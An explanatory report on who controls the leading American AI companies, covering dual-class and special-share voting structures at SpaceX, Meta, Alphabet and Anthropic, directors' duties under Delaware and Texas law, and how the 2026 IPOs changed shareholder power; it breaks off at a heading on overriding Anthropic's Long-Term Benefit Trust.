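# Who controls the leading AI companies, and how going public changes it

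## What does it mean to control an AI company?

Control of a company is the power to decide what it does and to choose the people who make its decisions. In a small firm, one owner usually has all of it. Frontier laboratories are the companies or divisions that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their founders, employees, investors and suppliers each have some control, as do governments. The main American laboratories are SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI; Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Meta; and Alphabet, the parent of Google. SpaceX held its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, in June 2026, and Anthropic held its own that November. They were the two largest IPOs on record. OpenAI is still private and does not plan to list before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest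 IPO*.

People can control an AI company in seven ways: by owning its shares, voting those shares, electing and removing its directors, running the business day to day, supplying money and computing power, doing the research, or making and enforcing the law. Suppose a laboratory plans to launch a newly trained model in two weeks, and its own testers find that the model can break into hospital computer networks. Whether someone could hold the model back, and how, would depend on which kind of control they had.

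### Owning shares and voting them

A share normally carries a claim on the company's value and a vote. A shareholder's economic stake is the fraction of the company's value they own, and their voting power is the fraction of shareholder votes they can cast. Companies can make these fractions differ by issuing several classes of share. The most common version, dual-class shares, gives insiders more votes per share than the public gets. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of American IPOs in 2025 involved more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

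Anthropic has separated voting power from ownership more than most companies. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* estimates that its seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, but a single special share gives them 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Amazon and Google each have stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them.

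Shareholders cannot stop the launch directly, even if they have votes. A shareholder who dislikes the plan can sell. One with votes can use them on the matters that go to shareholders. These are chiefly the election of directors, mergers, and changes to the charter (the company's founding document), and they do not include product releases. The law textbook at Open Casebook says that shareholders do not run the business, though people like to think they do.

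### Directors and executives

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, part of the state law that governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, the board of directors manages the business or directs those who manage it. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a seven-member board like Anthropic's, four directors could therefore meet and three of them could vote to postpone a model's release, unless the company's governing documents require more directors to be present or to agree.

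Boards meet only occasionally, so the chief executive and other managers usually set a product's launch date, and they can delay it on their own authority. The board's power over managers comes from its ability to hire and fire them, which *The Delaware Way*, a guide on Delaware's corporate law website, lists among a board's basic functions. Shareholders, in turn, elect the directors and can remove them. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of votes can usually remove a director with or without cause, but where one class of shares elects certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

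This rule matters at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, uses its own special share to elect four of the seven directors. If those four insisted on releasing the dangerous model, the trustees could replace them, but the public shareholders could not. The trustees could not cancel the launch themselves. They also could not fire the chief executive, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

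At SpaceX, only holders of Class B shares can dismiss Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls those votes. Boards normally have that power, and Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School called the SpaceX provision "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Other SpaceX directors might argue for postponing an xAI model, but they could not threaten to fire Musk if he refused, and he could vote most of them out.

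### What directors owe, and to whom

Delaying a launch costs money, and shareholders can sue the directors over it. A court would judge the directors by their fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act for the benefit of the company and its shareholders rather than themselves. Delaware law divides this into a duty of loyalty, which rules out self-dealing and bad faith, and a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and have informed themselves, a court will not second-guess their decision even if it turns out badly. A board that read the test results and postponed the launch would be fairly safe under this rule.

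But the board of a conventional company must be able to justify the delay as good for shareholders. Usually it can, because a model that shut down hospitals would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The delay is harder to justify when the harm would fall almost entirely on outsiders and the company would keep the profit.

The public benefit corporation exists for cases like that. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI both take this form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* sets a low bar for directors, who satisfy their duties in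 striking this balance if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Directors of a conventional company who sell control of it must seek the best price reasonably available. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a Delaware judge held that this rule does not bind a public benefit corporation. The company, a student lender called MPower Financing, was running out of cash. It accepted a rescue that let two existing lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in its 2021 funding round, and raised their holding from about 25% to about 85%. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal, and the judge dismissed the suit. The case was about a sale of control, so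 it applies to product launches only by analogy, but a board that gave up revenue for safety would surely cite it.

The same protection covers a board that weighs the danger and releases the model anyway. The hospitals could not use this statute to stop the release, because directors owe no duty under it to the people the public purpose is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% of the outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million bought roughly 24,000 shares. The listing therefore made it possible for many more people to sue, though they would still have to show that the directors had failed to meet the statute's low standard.

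A company that has the legal room to delay may not want to. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The blogger thezvi read the same document and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

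### Money, computing power and staff

An AI company still has to pay its bills while it delays a model. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and The Tech Portal puts the part due within twelve months at $69.8 billion. Some of its largest cloud contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the machines. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter on that scale, but an indefinite one might.

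Suppliers also have power over AI companies, though it is less precise. Anthropic pays SpaceX, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for access to its Colossus data centres, and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Next Wave Wire's *SpaceX IPO Filing Drops* (2026). By ending the contract, SpaceX can take away some of the hardware that Anthropic relies on to train and run its models, though it has no say over when Anthropic releases them.

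The staff have hardly any formal power over a launch, but they know the most about it. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, so the board's view of the hospital risk depends largely on what the testers write down and what their managers pass on. Researchers can also refuse to work on the release, resign, or go to the press.

Such pressure reversed the OpenAI board's decision in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, although the directors had every legal right to do so. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, campaigned for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable equity. He was back in five days, and two of the three directors who had voted him out and later lost the fight resigned. A board that cancelled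 a lucrative launch could face pressure from the same groups. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted when it designed its trust, told TheWrap that she could see something similar happening at Anthropic.

### Governments and courts

Lawmakers can settle the question for every company at once by requiring tests or a licence before release. Directors may not break the law to make a profit, so such a rule would bind even a founder with most of the votes. Without one, the state mostly acts after release. Cousins (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* that Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI over the design and safety of ChatGPT in June 2026. Its attorney general alleges that OpenAI released the product while concealing serious risks; OpenAI answered that it has industry-leading protections. Such a suit can punish a release and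 perhaps deter the next one, but the model is already in use by the time a court hears the case.

### What a listing changes

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and employees often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to chosen buyers at a set price. To list on a US stock exchange, the company must first file a prospectus on Form S-1, which sets out its finances, risks and ownership. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The SEC reviews what a prospectus discloses, but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment or whether the voting arrangements are wise.

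After the listing anyone can buy and sell shares, except that a lock-up temporarily bars existing holders from selling. At Anthropic, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, until about mid-May 2027, and up to 365 days for the co-founders and holders of more than 0.5%. Some shares can be sold earlier, including up to a tenth of other employees' holdings from the first day. Musk and certain large investors in SpaceX agreed to a 366-day lock-up, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*.

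Listed American companies must also report regularly to investors. They file three quarterly reports and one annual report a year, although the SEC proposed in May 2026 to let them report every six months instead (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026). A listed laboratory that postponed its main product would probably have to tell investors something about the effect on revenue.

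Investors can sue if the company misled them. If executives called the model safe while their own tests showed otherwise, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders would have a claim. That claim would be for the deception, so they would have no such case if the company had fully disclosed the danger before releasing the model. SpaceX's bylaws limit these suits by sending shareholders' securities claims to private arbitration and forbidding class actions, in which many small investors sue together, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). SpaceX also bars anyone who owns less than 3% of its shares from suing on the company's behalf. At the offer price, a 3% stake was worth more than $50 billion.

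Stock exchanges also have their own rules, including one that most directors be independent of management. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from several of these rules. SpaceX and Anthropic both qualify. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Most of Anthropic's directors are still independent, and Financial Express notes that only independent directors sit on its audit and pay committees.

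When a company goes public, its share classes and charter stay as they were. Insiders write both before the first outside buyer arrives, and afterwards the people who already hold the votes decide whether to change them. SpaceX states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot cast more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares they buy. They could try to embarrass management with a shareholder proposal, usually a non-binding motion at the annual meeting, but the SEC has moved to scrap its rules on such proposals (Beyoud, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*, September 2026).

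The companies stood as follows in December 2026, with Microsoft added for comparison:

| Company | Legal form | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Texas corporation | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Yes, since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation with a nonprofit parent | No |
| Meta | Conventional corporation | Yes, since 2012 |
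| Alphabet | Conventional corporation | Yes, since 2004 (as Google) |
| Microsoft | Conventional corporation | Yes, since 1986 |

Microsoft, which also builds AI models, has one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Its largest shareholders are fund managers, and none holds close to a majority. If enough investors thought the board had been reckless to release the hospital-breaking model, or had held it back for too long, they could elect a different board at the next annual meeting.

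## How do single founders keep control of listed companies?

A founder who takes a company public usually wants to raise money from outsiders without giving them a majority of the votes. Elon Musk at SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet have all done this with dual-class shares. The public buys shares with one vote or none, and the founders keep shares with ten votes each.

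### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of a company's shares, and each of those shares carries k votes. Everyone else owns the remaining 1 − x, with one vote per share. The founder's voting power is then:

kx / (kx + 1 − x)

If a founder holds a fraction x of a company's shares, with k votes each, and every other share has one vote, the founder has a majority when kx is greater than 1 − x. This means x must be greater than 1/(k + 1). When k is 10, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. With one vote per share, the founder would need more than half.

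| Founder's fraction of the shares | Voting power at ten votes per share |
|---|---|
| 40% | 87% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% |

If a founder with 40% of the shares sells half of them, their voting power falls only from about 87% to 71%. These figures assume that a share loses its extra votes when the founder sells it, which is the general rule at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet. The company can also issue new one-vote shares to pay staff or buy other businesses, and each issue reduces the founder's voting power only slightly.

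### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. xAI had bought the social network X a year earlier, and Musk controlled all three companies. xAI is now part of SpaceX's AI division, so whoever controls SpaceX also controls xAI.

Musk had 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX when it published its prospectus in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company then sold new Class A shares, which carry one vote each, to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his voting power after the sale at 82.3% if the underwriters, the banks selling the shares, used their full option to buy extra ones, which they did.

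Based on the share counts in that document, Musk owns about 46% of SpaceX. This includes 1.3 billion ten-vote Class B shares that he has not yet earned. He earns a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, the highest $7.5 trillion, and sets up a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on further market-value targets and on data centres outside Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which carry about a fifth of all SpaceX votes. Without them he would still have about 78% of the votes.

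Issuing new shares would hardly reduce Musk's control of SpaceX. The company estimated that buying Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, could take about 444 million new Class A shares, worth $60 billion at the offer price. Issuing that many would cut Musk's voting power by about half a percentage point.

Musk also has a protection that does not depend on the ten-to-one ratio. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of eight. All shareholders together elect the rest, so for now Musk can choose those too. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, or 3.6% of the company, so Musk could choose most of the board with a Class B stake only slightly larger than that, far below the 9.1% in the formula.

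Musk's unearned shares alone would let him block his own removal. If he sold every share he is free to sell once his lock-up ends, he would have about 45% of the overall vote but nearly three-quarters of the Class B vote, and only Class B holders can remove him. The unearned shares therefore protect the job at SpaceX that he must keep to earn them.

National Law Review notes that SpaceX has no sunset clause, which would end Musk's special votes after a set time or event. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their owner transfers them, but SpaceX exempts certain transfers within families and to certain entities. Some Class B shares could therefore keep their ten votes each after Musk no longer owns them. If he gave up most of his Class B shares and they converted, the other Class B holders could gain the power to choose most of the board, whatever the public shareholders wanted.

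### What SpaceX's other shareholders can do

As a controlled company, SpaceX does not need to have only independent directors on the committee that nominates directors and sets executives' pay, and it uses that exemption. Two of the committee's three members, Ira Ehrenpreis and Luke Nosek, count as independent under the exchange's rules, but the third, Antonio Gracias, does not.

Texas law, which governs SpaceX, gives directors more protection than Delaware law does. Texas has written the business judgment rule into statute, and a shareholder who sues must overcome it and then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Texas also allows SpaceX to require a stake of at least 3% to sue on the company's behalf.

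SpaceX applies a similar test to shareholder proposals other than director nominations. The shareholder or group making the proposal must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% of the votes combined, so no one can meet the second condition without soliciting him.

Under the bylaws described in June, a shareholder must first bring a claim to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial disputes. The claim goes to binding arbitration only if another court refuses, in a final judgment, to transfer it to the Business Court. If a court then rules out arbitration as well, the case goes to a federal court in Houston. This differs from Fortune's (2026) report in May that all shareholder claims must go to binding arbitration.

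SpaceX concedes that the first step is legally untested for claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the federal law on trading in shares, because that law reserves such claims for federal courts. The ban on class actions applies in every forum, and shareholders also give up jury trials. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) calls the system one of the most comprehensive that a major company has adopted when going public.

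SpaceX's charter also lets Musk own rival businesses, and he need not offer SpaceX every business opportunity he comes across. He also runs Tesla, which works with SpaceX on two early-stage projects called Macrohard and Terafab. If he developed a new AI system at Tesla or another company of his own, SpaceX's public shareholders could not rely on the charter to stop him.

### Meta

Zuckerberg's stake in Meta is much smaller than Musk's in SpaceX, so his control depends more heavily on the ten-to-one voting ratio. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2.196 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, in April 2026. Class B therefore made up 13.5% of the shares but carried 60.9% of the votes. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder resolution posted by the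 Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network.

If Zuckerberg sold Class B shares, they would generally convert to Class A. He could sell almost a third of them before losing his voting majority, assuming Meta issued no new shares and he had no Class A votes.

Zuckerberg's votes do not depend on his job, so he could resign as Meta's chief executive and still choose the directors. His death would not necessarily give public shareholders control either. When the company listed in 2012 as Facebook, it told investors that control could pass to a successor he chose.

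In 2016 Facebook proposed issuing new shares without votes. Zuckerberg planned to give most of his wealth to philanthropy, and the new shares would have let him give away or sell much more stock without losing his voting majority. In return, his special votes would have ended if he left the company's leadership. Shareholders brought a class action in Delaware, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, days before the trial was due to start. This also meant dropping the rule that would have ended Zuckerberg's special votes when he left. SpaceX's ban on class actions would make a similar suit against the company much harder to bring.

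### Alphabet

Page and Brin together hold 52% of Alphabet's votes with less than 11% of its stock, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder resolution. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders would decide the vote.

Alphabet already has the kind of non-voting shares that Facebook wanted. Its Class A shares carry one vote, Class B ten and Class C none, except where the law requires a vote. If a fraction z of all shares have no votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only (1 − z)/11 of the company for a majority of the votes. About 45% of Alphabet's shares are Class C, which lowers the threshold from 9.1% to 5%. Alphabet can pay employees in Class C shares indefinitely without reducing the founders' voting power.

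Page and Brin kept their votes when they gave up their executive jobs in 2019. Sundar Pichai has run the company since. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists both founders among the ten candidates for the board. They could still replace the directors, and a new board could replace Pichai.

Class B shares convert to Class A when their owner sells or transfers them, according to the 2026 share-offering document distributed by the investment bank Stifel. Google's founding rules also convert them when the owner dies. One founder can leave his votes to the other, but those shares convert nine months after the first founder dies. Founder control of Alphabet is therefore likely to end within the founders' lifetimes or soon afterwards, while control of Meta could pass to an heir.

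| | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Musk | Zuckerberg | Page and Brin |
| Economic stake | About 46%, including unearned shares | About 13% | Less than 11% |
| Voting power | 82.3% | About 61% | About 52% |
| Votes if the founder sells | Ten-vote shares generally convert | Ten-vote shares generally convert | Ten-vote shares convert |
| Votes if the founder leaves his job | Kept on the shares he has earned | Kept | Kept |

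Anthropic's founders use a different method, a single share that carries a fixed percentage of the votes.

### How outside shareholders have voted

Meta's other shareholders have voted against this arrangement many times. At the 2019 annual meeting, about 83% of outside investors' votes supported ending the dual-class structure, and 68% supported replacing Zuckerberg with an independent chairman, according to Open MIC, a group that works with activist shareholders. Both proposals failed because Zuckerberg voted against them.

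Shareholders tried again in May 2026, when a pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management proposed that Meta move to one vote per share. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* suggests doing so within seven years. According to Boardroom Alpha, which tracks company votes, NorthStar argued that Zuckerberg's control had enabled governance failures and large penalties. The board opposed the proposal, and Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat it.

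The published totals make such revolts look smaller than they are. Meta (2026) reported that 1.758 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in the May meeting, in person or by proxy. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they held 66% of the votes present. If every Class B share had opposed a proposal, it could have received at most 34%, and a result of 30% would mean that almost nine in ten Class A votes were in favour.

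Another proposal at the same meeting called for Meta to publish its voting results by share class, starting after the 2027 meeting. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2026), a coalition of investors, pointed out that this would only save outsiders from working out the split themselves and would not change anyone's voting rights.

Alphabet's results follow the same pattern. All ten shareholder proposals failed at its June 2026 meeting, including one for equal voting rights that received about 31% of the vote. If all the Class B shares opposed it, roughly nine in ten or more of the other votes supported it.

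These results show that outside shareholders dislike unequal votes, but not that they want to remove the founders. An investor can admire how Zuckerberg runs the company and still want the power to replace him if his decisions get worse. Most of these investors also knew the terms when they bought their shares, and can sell if they object.

### The case for founder control

Page and Brin made the best-known case for founder control in their letter to investors before Google's 2004 listing. They argued that outside pressure leads managers to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations, and that Google's share structure would protect the company from takeover and let them keep making risky investments.

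The argument about long horizons applies more to AI than to most businesses. SpaceX expects to spend heavily on computing for several years before its AI division makes a steady profit, and says it may choose long-term projects over ones with quicker returns. Directors who feared losing their seats after two bad years might cut that spending. A founder with a secure majority could also hold back a dangerous model while rivals released theirs, even if most shareholders wanted the revenue. But the same majority would let him release it over their objections, and the voting rules don't make either choice more likely.

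Protection from takeover is less important for companies of this size. At its offer price, SpaceX was worth almost $1.8 trillion, and few bidders could raise enough money to buy it. The more realistic threat is an activist fund that buys a few percent of the shares and persuades other investors to elect new directors. Dual-class shares stop this too, whether the fund wants to end a promising research programme or replace a chief executive who is running the company badly.

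A large economic stake gives founders some reason to use their power well. Musk owns 46% of SpaceX, so he would bear nearly half the loss from a decision that reduced its value. Zuckerberg, with about 13% of Meta, would bear about an eighth. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, has opposed unequal voting rights since 1985. In a letter to SpaceX shortly before its listing, it argued that votes should be proportional to holdings, and that boards should not give anyone more power over decisions than their ownership justifies (CII, 2026).

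### How founder control ages

In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste tested whether investors value founder control differently as a company gets older. They matched American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of share, and compared their valuations in the years after listing. They measured valuation with Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

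When they went public, the dual-class companies were worth more on average than their matches, but this premium disappeared about six to nine years later. The gap between the controllers' votes and their economic stakes also widened over time, as the formula predicts for founders who sell their shares slowly.

The early premium supports the founders' side, since investors seem to think some founders are worth backing at first. It is weaker evidence that the share structure itself raises a company's value. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are already eager to buy, so the companies that adopt dual-class shares may have been more promising from the start. The later decline is also hard to attribute to the share structure, because companies with unusually high initial valuations may lose some of that advantage whatever their voting rules.

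An average is also a poor guide to particular companies. Meta has been listed for 14 years and Alphabet for 22, counting from Google's listing, and both are among the most valuable companies in the world. SpaceX is harder to classify because it listed only in 2026, but Musk had already run it for more than two decades. Tobin's q measures value to investors, so a laboratory taking risks with other people's safety would lower it only if investors expected the company to pay for the harm.

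In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Kobi Kastiel and Lucian Bebchuk, the Harvard professor who called SpaceX's rule on removing Musk "not common", argued that the best person to lead a company when it lists may not be the best person 20 or 30 years later, when the technology and the market have changed and the founder has aged. One of their examples was Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they lose less money from their own mistakes.

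Bebchuk and Kastiel also explained why founders seldom give up control voluntarily, even when that would make the company more valuable. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and moving to one vote per share would raise its value by 5%, or $50 billion. The founder would gain only $5 billion but lose all of his control. If control is worth more than $5 billion to him, he will keep it, and the other shareholders will go without their $45 billion. If he sells down to 9.2%, he still has a majority of the votes, but his share of the gain falls to $4.6 billion, so he has even less reason to give up control.

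## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are traded?

Founder LLC and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control Anthropic, and its public shareholders belong to neither. The seven co-founders jointly own Founder LLC, through which they cast a majority of the general shareholder vote. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

### Five classes of stock

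Anthropic set out five classes of common stock in its October prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General shareholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
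| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Only what the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | None |

The public can buy only Class A shares. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, and so gains a vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. Whoever runs the fund cannot use them to influence ordinary shareholder votes.

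Class E is harder to interpret. According to thezvi, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and the class expires when the Class F share does. It matters mainly because of what employees might be able to do to the trust with the founders' help.

### How seven people vote one share

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

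Each of the LLC's seven members has one vote, and any four can decide how to vote the Class F share. Some decisions need a higher threshold, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a news site's account of the final prospectus. Unlike Musk at SpaceX, Dario Amodei needs at least three colleagues to vote with him.

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares have A votes between them, the Class F share has w votes, where:

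w / (w + A) = 0.501

This makes w about 1.004 times A. For every 1,000 new Class A shares Anthropic issues, the Class F share gains about 1,004 votes, which keeps its weight at 50.1%.

The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million for each of them, or 1.70 billion in total, including certain stock options. Each founder's own stock carries about 1.6% of the general vote, which adds about 11.2% to the 50.1% the seven hold together. That gives them roughly 61% of the vote and everyone else about 39%.

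Founders can vote their own Class A shares as they like, even against the LLC's decision. If four founders directed the Class F share one way, and the other three and every public shareholder voted against them, the four would still win with about 56.5% of the vote.

Selling shares affects this control far less than it would under the ten-vote system that Meta and Alphabet use. The seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic. The table shows their voting power as they sell or give away Class A shares, alongside that of a group that starts with the same stake but has ten votes per share. It assumes that Anthropic issues no new shares and that whoever receives the founders' shares votes independently of them.

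| Founders' combined economic stake | Voting power at Anthropic | Voting power with ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 53% |
| 5% | 56% | 34% |
| 2% | 52% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 50.3% | 2% |

The third row is close to what the founders have promised. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave the seven founders with about 2% of the company and a majority of the votes. Any four of them would together own about 1.1%. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares without losing their say over the Class F share.

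The founders lose this control if they cannot agree. When no position has a majority inside the LLC, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a merger. If 60% of the Class A votes are for the merger, 60% of the Class F votes are too, so the Class A vote determines the result. Shareholders other than the founders have almost 78% of the Class A votes, so they could then decide the matter.

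### Which decisions belong to whom

Founder LLC has a majority of the votes on every matter put to shareholders as a whole, including mergers, most charter amendments, shareholder proposals, and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Class A holders also vote on these matters, but Anthropic tells them that they generally cannot change a result "regardless of how they vote".

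Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger or charter amendment before the shareholders vote on it. The trust selected four of the seven directors, who can block such a proposal, and the founders have enough votes to defeat any that reaches shareholders, so neither side can sell the company alone. An outside bidder who bought every Class A share that the founders do not own would have less than 39% of the vote and could not be sure of electing any directors. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

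The trust has no vote on these general matters and does not manage the business. It can act against Dario Amodei only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Four votes on the seven-member board would normally be enough to dismiss him.

Finding those four votes might be difficult. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) lists the four directors the trust had appointed as of April 2026. Three were outsiders: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, software executive Jay Kreps, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was Daniela Amodei. If she refused to vote against her brother, the three outsiders would need support from a director elected by shareholders, or the trust would have to replace her first. Fried and Reiter write that the charter then in force apparently let the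 trust remove directors it had appointed at any time and for any reason.

The other three directors in April were Dario Amodei; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Razavi held a seat reserved for certain holders of preferred stock, the class that private investors usually buy. Under the new structure, the general vote fills every seat that the trust does not, so the founders can choose those directors.

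If Anthropic's testers found that a new model could break into hospital networks, the four Class T directors might vote to hold it back while the founders wanted to release it. Founder LLC could replace the other three directors, but the four would still have a majority. The founders would have to persuade those four or the trustees, or find a way to override the trust.

### The trust since 2023

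Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and picked the first five trustees itself. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

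Trustees serve one-year terms. The sitting trustees choose the next ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive, and shareholders have no vote. The trustees could presumably drop a colleague by not reappointing them.

Only Shah, who now chairs the trust, remains from the original five trustees. By January 2026 the trust was down to three members: Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Cuéllar had left the trust by the October filing, leaving one of the five seats empty.

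The trust's power over the board grew in stages. At first it could choose one of five directors. It was due to gain a second seat in May 2026, or earlier if Anthropic raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion. In December 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust still elected only one director. Anthropic then raised money much faster than the timetable was designed for, including $30 billion in one round in February 2026. By April the trust had appointed four directors to an enlarged board of seven.

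The charter that Fried and Reiter examined also prevented the company from adding board seats to outnumber those four. Without the trust's consent, Anthropic could add seats only if the trust elected at least half of them. Adding two seats would have given the trust at least five of nine, and adding four at least six of eleven.

But the same charter put limits on the trust's majority. The company had to give the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions, but the trust could not veto them. Fried and Reiter say in their main discussion that the trust has no veto rights, but in a table comparing Anthropic with OpenAI they credit it with a veto over changes to the public benefit purpose.

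Some board decisions also needed the approval of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the board. Four of seven directors make up only 57%, so the trust's appointees could not make these decisions alone. A private agreement with investors listed the decisions, and Fried and Reiter could not tell how many there were. Companies usually end such investor rights when they go public.

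### Who can override the trust

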